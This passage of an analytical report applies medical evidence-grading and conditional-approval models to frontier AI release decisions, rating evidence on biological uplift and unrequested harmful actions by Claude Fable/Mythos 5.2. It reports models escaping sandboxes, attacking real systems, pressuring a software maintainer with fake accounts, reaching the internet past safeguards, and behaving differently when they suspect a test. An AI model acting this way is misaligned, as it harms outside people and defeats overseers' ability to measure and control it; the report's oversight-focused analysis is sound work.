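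Audits may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026, companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may have to start before they know which standards to check against.

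An audit is also narrower than a panel's judgement. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedure without considering whether the release was wise. Anthropic's yearly outside review, for example, covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Unless the new standards go further, the accord will provide better evidence that companies keep their promises, but no independent view of whether those promises are enough.

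### The case for a consensus body

Some researchers want scientists to agree on more of the evidence before anyone decides. In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Bommasani (2025) argues that AI has many ways to produce evidence and a few to summarise it, but no established way to form a consensus about it. NeurIPS is the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 people attending in person in 2024. Bommasani proposes that it try a standing working group, a dedicated track for papers, and debates with surveys of researchers before and after.

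The model for the panel is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Governments and organisations nominate candidates, and a bureau selects authors from among them for expertise and balance. The authors decide by reasoned agreement, not by vote, and use standard phrases tied to numerical probabilities where they remain unsure. Governments edit the summary line by line, but scientists can veto a change that misstates the science.

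Bommasani suggests starting with mostly technical questions, such as which tests of a model are valid and whether the computing power used in training is a good guide to how dangerous the model is. Answers would help anyone rating the evidence for a release. Each developer now largely chooses its own tests, and an outsider who doubts them has no agreed standard to cite.

The *International AI Safety Report* already does part of this work. Its 2025 edition had 96 expert authors and an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the OECD, the EU and the UN. Bommasani calls it the best synthesis available, though he helped write it. The report identifies existing consensus but isn't meant to create it. Bommasani thinks this shouldn't change, because each edition already takes more than a hundred people many months.

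Bommasani acknowledges the most important drawback of focusing on consensus. Critics of the IPCC argue that it concentrates on expected outcomes, where scientists can agree on numbers, and plays down extreme possibilities. Experts disagree most about AI's extreme risks, so a body that reported only what everyone accepted might say little about the outcomes that matter most to a release decision. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI companies for funding, and many of its attendees work for them. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules could manage this, as they do for reviewing papers, but recusing a reviewer from one paper is much easier than recusing a whole conference from questions about its sponsors' main business.

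The IPCC describes its work as relevant to policy but not prescriptive. In GRADE's terms, it does the review team's job but not the panel's. Even if a consensus body for AI worked perfectly, it could only help to rate the evidence on a model. Someone would still have to weigh the benefits against the harms and recommend whether to release it.

### Whether an independent panel could work

A panel that followed the medical model would consider that evidence, hear from the developer and publish a recommendation with its reasons. It would face four practical problems.

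Independent panel members are hard to find because people who understand frontier models often work or used to work for the companies that build them, or depend on those companies for funding and access. Anthropic acknowledges that no well-established organisations exist for the kind of review it wants. The independent experts are also a small group. For example, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) led the latest *International AI Safety Report*, and its writing group includes Bommasani. One of its chapter leads, Malcolm Murray, also coauthored the scoring of the twelve frameworks.

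Still, the shortage is probably easier to manage than it looks. The report's lead writers and chapter leads worked independently or for universities, research institutes and nonprofits. Voting members need to know how to judge evidence, but not how to build a frontier model. Biosecurity specialists, statisticians and people who have run safety reviews in other industries could fill many of the seats, with company engineers available to answer questions. Members would have to declare advocacy as well as financial interests, because someone who has campaigned for a pause in AI development, or against regulating it, has a position to defend.

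A panel can't publish everything about how a model might help someone make a weapon. Medicine has dealt with a milder version of this problem. WHO relies on an X-ray library that FIND keeps private, and the European breast screening group deliberates in confidence. Under rules like Anthropic's for reviewers, a panel could see nearly everything and publish its conclusions, along with its opinion of what the company withheld. Members would have to keep secrets and, for some threats, hold security clearances, which would further shrink the pool of candidates.

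Guidelines can take years, but most of that time goes into gathering evidence. The endoscopy society went from inviting applications to voting in under two months because another panel had already prepared the tables. A standing AI panel could agree on its questions and thresholds in advance and then need only a few weeks per model. Developers would have to give the panel the results and access to the model well before the planned release date. If they handed everything over in the final week, the panel could do little more than endorse a decision they had already made.

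WHO panels have no legal authority over health ministries, but their advice matters because the ministries don't make the products they buy. An AI developer deciding whether to release its own model could ignore a panel it disliked. Governments can intervene, as the US Commerce Department did with Fable 5, but that order came after the model's release.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed outside judgement in principle, but neither has given an outside body a vote on its own releases. Anthropic writes that third parties should ideally determine whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment and support independent assessments.

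A panel could be useful even if it couldn't block a release. A law could require a developer to submit its evidence, wait for the panel's vote, and publish a reply to the majority and to any dissent before releasing the model. The developer would still decide, but only after hearing from people with nothing to gain from the release and answering them publicly.

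## Grading the evidence behind a frontier AI release

Before an independent panel could vote on a release, someone would have to prepare an evidence profile for it. Frontier developers instead publish system cards, which are much longer than a profile but have no standard column for the certainty of the evidence on each outcome.

Decisions to release recent models rely heavily on two claims, that a model does not materially help a novice cause biological harm and that it rarely takes harmful actions nobody asked for. No guideline panel has rated the evidence for either claim. The ratings below are this report's own illustration, and a panel that could see developers' unpublished tests might rate the evidence differently.

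### Writing the claims as questions

The example here is Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable and Mythos as the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while organisations must apply for Mythos, which has looser ones. A claim about "the model" could therefore refer to either product, and a test of one is only indirect evidence about the other.

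The distinction matters most for biology, because Anthropic no longer claims that the model itself is of little use to a novice. Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 that the model could "meaningfully help" someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Its remaining claim is about the model and its safeguards together.

| | Biological harm | Harmful actions nobody asked for |
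|---|---|---|
| Who | People with basic technical training who want to make a known biological weapon | Anyone the model's actions could affect |
| Model and safeguards | Fable 5.2 with its public safeguards | Fable 5.2 with its public safeguards, working as an agent |
| Compared with | The internet without AI models | Not using an AI agent |
| Outcome | Making a pathogen that could injure people | Serious harm from an action outside the model's instructions |
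| Threshold | The share who succeed rises by half | One such action per million tasks |

Both thresholds are value judgements, and a panel could defend others. The comparator for biology is the internet without AI, because keeping it fixed stops small increases from accumulating, as it does with TB software.

### Whether the product helps a novice make a weapon

Frontier models already outscore experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. These benchmarks test the models' answers, but not whether a novice could use those answers in a laboratory.

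*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is the largest public trial of whether AI models' answers help novices with laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks. Together the tasks resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus used was harmless. Participants were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models ran without safety classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests.

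Very few people completed the three core tasks: 4 of 77 (5.2%) with AI and 5 of 76 (6.6%) without it, a ratio of 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62). The models helped most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, though chance could explain that gap. In molecular cloning, the models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

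Because completions were rare, Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of some benefit. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

The trial was far too small to show that AI doesn't help novices, though a developer could quote its main result as proof. The interval for the core tasks runs from 50 fewer successes with AI to 107 more per 1,000 novices like these. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 640 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate. If AI made no difference, it would take about 1,800 people to show that AI raises the rate by no more than half.

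The trial is also indirect evidence about Fable 5.2, and the differences could make it either understate or overstate how much the model would help an attacker. The trial's models were more than a year old when Fable 5.2 came out, and a newer model would probably help more. Its participants faced no safeguards, but Fable's users do. A determined attacker might also have human helpers and more than eight weeks, but would probably not have a fully equipped laboratory on the first day.

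Other studies test only work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written biology questions over two months, and 47 people with scientific training and programming experience attempted longer coding tasks. Such studies are easier to run and to repeat with new models, but they omit the laboratory work at which most of Hong's participants failed.

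Developers also ask experts to probe their models. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of one such exercise from the system card. Sixteen people worked on a scenario about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

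This exercise mostly bears on a different danger, whether a model could replace the rare experts needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 could not replace them. Mowshowitz agrees but asks what higher number would have changed the company's mind. Raters who follow Core GRADE have to answer that kind of question before they see the results.

Since Anthropic accepts that the unguarded model could help, most of the claim depends on the safeguards. The records of use are mixed. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked misuse that could have supported biological weapons (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says It Blocked Misuse of Its AI*, 2026). This is evidence that some people attempt such misuse and that the company catches some of them, but nobody can count the attempts it missed. Safeguards can also fail without anyone bypassing them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed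 that its bioweapon classifiers had been off during 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months (Constantin, *Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026).

| Reason | Judgement on the biological claim | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | The best evidence is a randomised trial | Starts at high |
| Risk of bias | Researchers registered the plan in advance, assessors were blinded, and only 4 of 76 people in the control group reported using AI | None |
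| Inconsistency | Only one large laboratory trial is public | None |
| Indirectness | Old models, no safeguards, students instead of attackers, a harmless virus | Down two |
| Imprecision | Nine completions in all, and an interval that crosses the threshold widely | Down two |
| Publication bias | Developers need not publish their own trials | Suspected |
| **Certainty** | | **Very low** |

Indirectness or imprecision alone would reduce the rating to low. A larger trial of the same kind would not be enough, because it would still provide little evidence about the safeguards.

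### What the new guidelines for trials would change

More uplift trials are likely, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) is meant to make them easier to compare. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "uplift" for help to people who intend harm, whereas OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one version of a model to the next, so a panel that pooled studies of both would get a meaningless average.

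The paper sets out 33 guidelines under five principles, which correspond fairly well to GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating. Internal validity (whether access to AI caused the difference) corresponds to risk of bias. Construct validity (whether the researchers measured the ability that matters) and external validity (whether the result applies to other people, tasks and models) correspond to indirectness. Statistical conclusion validity corresponds to imprecision, and transparency makes publication bias easier to detect. None of the principles matches inconsistency, because the guidelines are for designing and judging one trial at a time.

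Medicine has reporting standards for trials of AI, but these mostly assume a product that stays the same. The new guidelines recommend fixing the model version for the length of a trial. Hong and colleagues let participants switch freely among models from the three companies, so their result is about access to a changing set of models. That is closer to what an attacker would have, but it makes the result harder to apply to any particular release. Fixing the version would give a clearer result about one model, but that model may soon be out of date.

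The guidelines also require new causal claims to meet a significance level of 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. This is sensible for a claim that AI improves students' grades, where the main risk is a false discovery. It can do harm when the claim is about safety, because a stricter test makes it easier to report "no significant effect". At the 0.005 level, a trial would need about 1,080 people, seven times as many as Hong's, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. The guidelines reduce this danger by asking researchers to emphasise effect sizes and confidence intervals. For a release decision, a non-inferiority test like the one WHO suggests for TB software would be better still, because it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

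### Whether the model takes harmful actions nobody asked for

Uplift trials study what people do with a model, while the claim about unrequested actions is about what a model does by itself when it works as an agent, for example by running code or using websites.

The most encouraging result comes from a test in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that Anthropic deliberately weakened to see whether models would exploit the gaps. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. The test of Mythos 5.2 had more than 1,800 scenarios, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *米アンソロピック、最上位AI「Fable 5.2」公開 料金2割下げ 攻撃用途は審査制の「Mythos」に*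 (2026). If the scenarios were independent, the 95% interval for Mythos 5.2's rate runs from about 2.3% to 3.9%, so chance does not explain the improvement over Mythos 5.

A less reassuring result came from AISI in July. Its testers asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

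*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, and the models had been told they were in a simulation. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts in its own records. It found the fourth later, in a set the first search had missed, and then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts without finding anything else as serious.

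Depending on the source, the rate of serious incidents is one in 5 runs, one in 47,000 transcripts or one in 120 million. The last figure is nearly worthless as a measure of safety because most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access, and a model in a properly closed environment has little opportunity to harm outsiders. Even the 9.2 million transcripts that the first pass flagged for closer review include many in which nothing dangerous was possible. The denominator for colonoscopies is obvious because the procedure could perforate any patient's bowel, but calculating a rate for agents requires defining an opportunity to do harm, and developers have no agreed definition.

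The detectors are imperfect too. Both searches of Anthropic's transcripts relied on AI to find the incidents. AISI uses an AI monitor to count cheating attempts in its tests and treats the counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some.

An outside review could reassure a panel about such problems, but the terms of one recent review were weak. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's August assessment of misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but did neither. Still, if companies can veto reviews, readers can't know whether less favourable ones went unpublished. METR expects different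 terms in future.

| Reason | Judgement on the claim about unrequested actions | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | Counts of events that would not happen without the agent, as with injuries from colonoscopy | Starts at high |
| Risk of bias | The developer designed and scored much of the evidence, and detectors miss cases | Down one |
| Inconsistency | Rates differ enormously, but so do the models, the settings and the denominators | None |
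| Indirectness | The model often suspects a test, and some tests switched off the public safeguards | Down two |
| Imprecision | Too few relevant tests to exclude one serious harm per million tasks | Down one |
| Publication bias | A developer could veto an outside review | Suspected |
| **Certainty** | | **Very low** |

The evidence would get a higher rating for a narrower question. Mythos 5.2 almost certainly left this sandbox less often than Mythos 5 did, and a panel could reasonably have high certainty about that. It is much less clear whether Mythos 5.2 also behaves better in ordinary use. An improvement this large would normally be a reason to raise the rating, but newer models more often suspect a test, and that difference could explain the improvement.

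### When the model recognises the test

Developers and researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". AISI tracks it in pre-release tests (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of these tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), also gives the figure.

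A program that scores chest X-rays gives the same image the same score whether it comes from FIND's private library or a clinic in Malawi. The TB evidence was indirect because the people studied differed from the people a programme would screen, and researchers can reduce that mismatch by studying a more representative group. With a frontier model, the test itself can create a mismatch, because the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Running more tests doesn't fix this, nor does keeping the questions secret. More realistic tests help only if the model can no longer tell them from real work.

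If the 96% figure also held for the 1,800 sandbox scenarios, only 72 of them would show how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The model left the sandbox about 56 times. If these failures were spread evenly, about 2 were among those 72 scenarios, and the 3.1% rate applies to them too. If the model left the sandbox only when it didn't suspect a test, all 56 failures were among those 72, a rate of 78%. That extreme is very unlikely, but the overall percentage can't rule it out.

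A panel needs an estimate of how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that the Mythos 5.2 system card does little or nothing to estimate this effect. The card does report how common awareness is. Investigators used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scored how strongly recognition of a test shaped a concrete choice. The score was 6 or more out of 10 in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. These percentages don't show whether awareness made the choices better or worse.

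Awareness of being tested can make a model look safer, as hospital staff may wash their hands more often when an inspector is on the ward, but it may also make a model behave worse. In their study of the AISI incident, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated, and attacked them. Believing that nothing was real may have made its behaviour worse. Yet when AISI replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the attack rate didn't fall, so the stated belief may have been more of an excuse than a cause.

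A panel therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by adding a fixed allowance to the failure rate, but it can treat good and bad results differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. That seems right, because a model that attacks a real person it mistakes for a simulated one is still dangerous. Good behaviour by a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because real users won't always give it grounds for suspicion.

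### What a run of clean tests can show

Even if no model could recognise a test, rare failures would be hard to rule out. Suppose a model causes serious harm in a fraction *p* of tasks. The chance that it causes none in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible is the one at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

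because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the rule that applied earlier to people with low TB scores, but a frontier model may have a billion uses. The table shows what the rule allows at that scale.

| Tests without a serious harm | Highest plausible rate | Serious harms at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | 1 in 600 | 1.7 million |
| 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
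| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 3,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

These figures are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower. Most uses are also simple requests that give the model no chance to do serious damage, so a billion uses may include only a few million in which it could.

But the rule can give too low a bound for three reasons. First, it assumes that the tests are independent, and testers often write many versions of one situation. If 1,800 scenarios were variations on 60 situations, and the model responded the same way to every version of a situation, the developer would effectively have 60 tests and a bound of 1 in 20. Second, the rule assumes that someone notices every failure. If a monitor catches only half of them, the bound doubles. Third, it assumes that the tests resemble a random sample of future uses, but people who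 want a model to misbehave will search for inputs that make it do so.

To show that a single version meets the threshold of one serious harm per million tasks, a developer would need three million independent, realistic tests of it, with no serious harm in any of them. Automated testing might produce that many tests, but they probably wouldn't be independent or realistic. Records of real use can be both, but they accumulate only after release.

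### Evidence that expires

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced both models on 9 June. Version 5.1 followed 84 days later, on 1 September, and version 5.2 followed 69 days after that, on 9 November.

Hong and colleagues published their trial 237 days after its first laboratory session. If another team had started the same trial with Fable 5 on the day it came out and worked at the same speed, its results would appear at the start of February 2027 and would be about a model that Anthropic had already replaced twice.

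A product can change even if its model doesn't. To reduce false alarms, Anthropic made Fable 5 block about 85% fewer biology requests in August 2026, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). A trial of Fable 5 with its June safeguards would have been indirect evidence about the version in use by the autumn. The new safeguards may have been just as safe, since most of the requests no longer blocked could have been harmless, but someone would have had to test them to find out.

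*The AI Evaluability Gap* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) lists "temporal validity" among six properties that evidence for a deployment decision should have, meaning that the evidence has to remain current. GRADE has no separate category for this. Raters would treat evidence from an older version as indirect, which works if they can say how much the new version differs. With TB software, evaluators can easily find out by running the new version on the same X-rays. Developers can likewise rerun automated tests, including attempts to get past the safeguards, on every version, but they can't repeat eight weeks of laboratory work by 153 people each time.

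Evidence that a model has a capability usually applies to later versions too, but evidence that it lacks one goes out of date. If novices in the trial had done much better with the models of 2025, a panel could be fairly confident that an unguarded model from 2026 would help them at least as much. Because they did only slightly better, if at all, the panel can conclude little from the trial about newer models.

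### What a profile adds to a system card

There has been at least one earlier attempt to bring GRADE ratings into AI safety, a proposal for an evidence gap map. Such maps, which international organisations such as WHO and UNICEF produce, are grids that show which questions have good evidence and which have none. In the proposal's example, the rows were policies that might change the pace of AI progress, such as taxes, sanctions and treaties, and the columns were data, algorithms and computing power. Each cell held a made-up rating of high, medium or low to show the format.

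A reader replied that such a map works only when people in a field have agreed on which outcomes matter. This was the proposal's main weakness. Data, algorithms and computing power are inputs to AI progress, and at best surrogates for harm or benefit to people. A profile for one product and one harm is less ambitious, but its outcome is specific enough for raters to argue about.

A profile would improve a system card most by separating the size of a risk from the certainty of the estimate. In its card for version 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after the incidents in cybersecurity tests. A reader can't tell whether Anthropic now expects more harm or is just less sure of its earlier estimate. A profile would list the risk and the certainty separately, so the certainty rating could change while the risk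 estimate stayed the same.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) already divides its argument about misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely". It also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. But "very unlikely" is an estimate of probability, and a reader would also want to know how good the evidence for it is. Anthropic could add a certainty rating for each claim, with reasons, in a page or two.

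The reasons for each rating would also show which research is worth paying for. The biology claim now depends on the current safeguards, so repeated outside attempts to defeat them would be more useful than another small trial with an old model, which wouldn't change the rating. On unrequested actions, a credible estimate of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test would add much more than a thousand more sandbox scenarios.

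The ratings themselves would be less useful. Almost any new frontier model would get "very low" on both claims, so the rating couldn't help anyone choose between a careful developer and a careless one. Raters would probably also disagree about individual reasons, as they do in medicine. A developer that published a profile should therefore expect readers to focus on the reasons rather than the final rating. An outside test of the safeguards or a better estimate of evaluation awareness would appear there as progress, even if the rating stayed at "very low".

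## Releasing with conditions and a date for review

Much of the evidence that could improve a "very low" rating for a frontier model comes only from real use, so a developer can't get it by delaying release. New drugs, vaccines and devices often pose the same problem, and medicine has several ways of letting some people use a product while researchers learn more about it. The supplier must meet certain conditions, and failing to meet them can end the product's use. This differs from a conditional recommendation in GRADE, which leaves patients and doctors free to decline a treatment.

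### Four medical arrangements

| Arrangement | Condition | Who enforces it | What would end the use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research only | Patients get the product only within a study | Ethics committees, and health services that won't pay for it otherwise | The study finishes or finds harm |
| NICE early value assessment | Hospitals may use the product while its maker collects specified evidence | NICE, when it reviews the product | Poor results, or too little evidence at the review |
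| Malaria vaccine pilots | Only certain areas of three countries offer the vaccine, and researchers monitor deaths and illness there | Health ministries and WHO | Confirmation of a suspected harm |
| Accelerated drug approval | The company must run a trial to confirm the benefit | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | A failed or neglected trial, if the FDA acts on it |

Restricting a treatment to research works best when a study is already open. In April 2020 the UK's chief medical officers urged hospitals to enrol covid-19 patients in trials and discouraged them from giving unproven drugs outside them. By June the RECOVERY trial had found that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a steroid, saved lives. If nobody is running a study, the same restriction amounts to a ban, and it can last indefinitely because no new evidence arrives that could justify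 lifting it.

NICE often restricts AI products to research because the evidence for them is insufficient. *Health Technologies Using Artificial Intelligence* counted 16 NICE guidance documents on products that involve AI, and 10 of them restricted the product to research for this reason.

Early value assessment is NICE's quicker procedure for promising technologies. Its committee can allow a product into England's health service for a limited time, restrict it to research or reject it. NICE usually also publishes a plan of the evidence it still wants. In January 2024, it endorsed two AI programs for diagnosing stroke but made the companies responsible for producing the missing data (McCarty, 2024, *UK's NICE easing into artificial intelligence for stroke*). NICE allowed the six polyp detectors for four years on similar terms.

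NICE has little power over what happens before the review. It doesn't oblige hospitals to buy these products, and its main sanction against a company that collects no data is to withdraw its support at the review. For AI that analyses chest X-rays, NICE set no review date and said it would look again only if new evidence was likely to change its recommendations. Having no review date is safe for a product confined to research, because the product stays confined to research if the company does nothing. But if hospitals already use the product, the company can keep its customers without collecting any data.

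It is probably too early to say how many companies will deliver the missing evidence. *NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) found that the most common essential gap was in evidence of effectiveness (15 cases, or 56%), because researchers had not compared the product with standard care or had not followed patients for long enough. A hospital already using the product needs this basic information.

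### The malaria vaccine pilots

RTS,S was the first licensed malaria vaccine. Its main trial randomised 8,922 young children and 6,537 infants in Africa to the vaccine or a control vaccine. The vaccine worked, but the trial had three worrying results. Among the young children, the two vaccinated groups had 21 cases of meningitis and the control group had 1. Cerebral malaria, which affects the brain, was more common too, with 43 cases in the vaccinated groups and 10 in the control group. Deaths from any cause were also higher among vaccinated girls than among girls in the control group, at 2.4% against 1.3% (Guerra Mendoza, 2019).

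Each group contained about a third of the children, so cerebral malaria affected roughly 7.2 per 1,000 vaccinated children and 3.4 per 1,000 of the others. The ratio is 2.15, with a 95% interval from about 1.1 to 4.3. This interval only just excludes no effect, which is weak evidence when researchers have examined many outcomes, because some will differ by chance. Guerra Mendoza considered the meningitis and cerebral malaria results likely to be chance findings, but too serious to leave unexamined.

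WHO asked for pilots before it would recommend the vaccine widely. In 2019 Ghana, Kenya and Malawi began to offer it through their ordinary immunisation programmes. According to NEJM Journal Watch, researchers had divided the pilot areas into 158 clusters and randomised them to introduce the vaccine early or late, so the late clusters served as a control group. Researchers recorded deaths among children aged 1 to 59 months throughout the pilot areas and watched for meningitis and severe malaria at 18 hospitals (Asante, 2024). They also surveyed families to see whether children were getting their doses.

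After 24 months they had enough data to check each suspected harm. The table compares the pilots' results with those of the earlier trial.

| | Ratio in the trial | Ratio in the pilots (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Meningitis, vaccine against control | About 10 | 0.63 (0.22 to 1.79) |
| Cerebral malaria, vaccine against control | 2.15 | 1.03 (0.61 to 1.74) |
| Deaths | 1.8 among girls, vaccine against control | 1.03 for the vaccine's effect in girls relative to boys (0.88 to 1.21) |

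These results make increases as large as the trial's very unlikely, but they don't prove that the vaccine is harmless, since a 50% increase in meningitis would still fit the data. The pilots compared whole areas, where some eligible children missed their doses, so any real effect would look smaller than it was. But even if only 70% of the children had been vaccinated, a true ratio of 2.15 would have appeared as about 1.8, just outside the interval for cerebral malaria.

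Hospital admissions for severe malaria fell by 32% (interval 5% to 51%) and deaths from causes other than injury fell by 9% (interval 0% to 18%). The preliminary findings contributed to WHO's 2021 decision to recommend widespread use of the vaccine in areas with moderate to high malaria transmission. In a later analysis, the reduction in deaths was 13%, according to Gavi's *RTS,S vaccine pilot*.

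Of the four arrangements, the pilots are the best model for releasing something with a suspected harm. The researchers knew in advance which harms they were looking for, they had a control group, and the vaccine could not be used elsewhere until WHO had seen the results. But European regulators gave the vaccine a favourable opinion in 2015, and the pilots did not give their first dose until 2019. Gavi quotes Mary Hamel, who led the pilot programme, as saying that RTS,S and a similar vaccine could save "tens of thousands of lives each year". Limited supplies would have slowed any rollout, but the delay before the pilots probably led to children's deaths and added little knowledge.

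The pilots also raised a consent problem. In 2020 Peter Doshi reported in the *BMJ* that parents were not being told their children were in a study. Charles Weijer, a bioethicist, called this a serious breach of international ethical standards. WHO replied that the countries were introducing the vaccine as part of routine immunisation, for which parents give consent by bringing their children. That defence is reasonable for an established vaccine, but weaker when one purpose of the programme is to find out whether the vaccine increases deaths among girls.

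### Accelerated approval and its late trials

Since 1992 the FDA has allowed companies to sell some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate outcome, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a trial to confirm the benefit. If the trial fails to do so, or the company doesn't pursue it properly, the FDA can withdraw the drug.

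Accelerated approval gets some excellent drugs to patients early. Imatinib, which turned a deadly form of leukaemia into a manageable disease, reached American patients this way in 2001. But once a company is selling a drug, it has little reason to hurry a trial that might end the sales. In 2022 the US health department's inspector general found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals had unfinished confirmatory trials. About a third of the 104 had a trial past its original completion date, and four had trials that were 5 to 12 years late.

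Even a failed trial may not end a drug's use quickly. The FDA approved Makena in 2011 to prevent premature birth. Because American women could then get the drug from their doctors, they had little reason to risk a placebo, and most participants in the confirmatory trial came from other countries. In 2019 the trial found no benefit. The company argued that the result might not apply to American women and contested the FDA's proposal to withdraw the drug, which stayed on the market until 2023.

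Some drugs also keep their approval without showing that patients live longer or better. Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs for more than five years after accelerated approval. The FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, but only 20 of the 46 had improved survival or quality of life in a confirmatory trial.

The malaria vaccine was limited to the pilot areas until good evidence arrived. A drug given accelerated approval is already on sale and stays there until someone acts on bad evidence. This difference probably explains much of the gap in how fast the studies finished. Congress partly accepted this reasoning in a 2022 law that lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval and withdraw a drug more quickly.

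### Conditions on frontier models

Anthropic already attaches conditions to its strongest models by offering one underlying model in two forms. When it launched the first public version, Fable 5, in June 2026, an older model answered requests on certain risky topics. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. The other form, Mythos 5, had some safeguards lifted and went to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. By November, Anthropic was inviting applications from organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research through what it calls verification programmes.

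This arrangement is sensible because a laboratory studying vaccines can use abilities that the public version blocks, and Anthropic knows whom to question if something goes wrong. But unlike restricting a drug to a clinical trial, restricting access to a model doesn't by itself produce evidence. A company can also relax the restriction on its own. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a public version less than three months after it considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model. The safeguards may have improved enough in that time, but no outside body had to agree that they had.

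OpenAI sets its conditions by stage and reviews a model before staff use it and again before release. OpenAI says that during research, training runs without live internet access and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that the company paused training of its most capable models in September because one had got around security safeguards and reached the internet.

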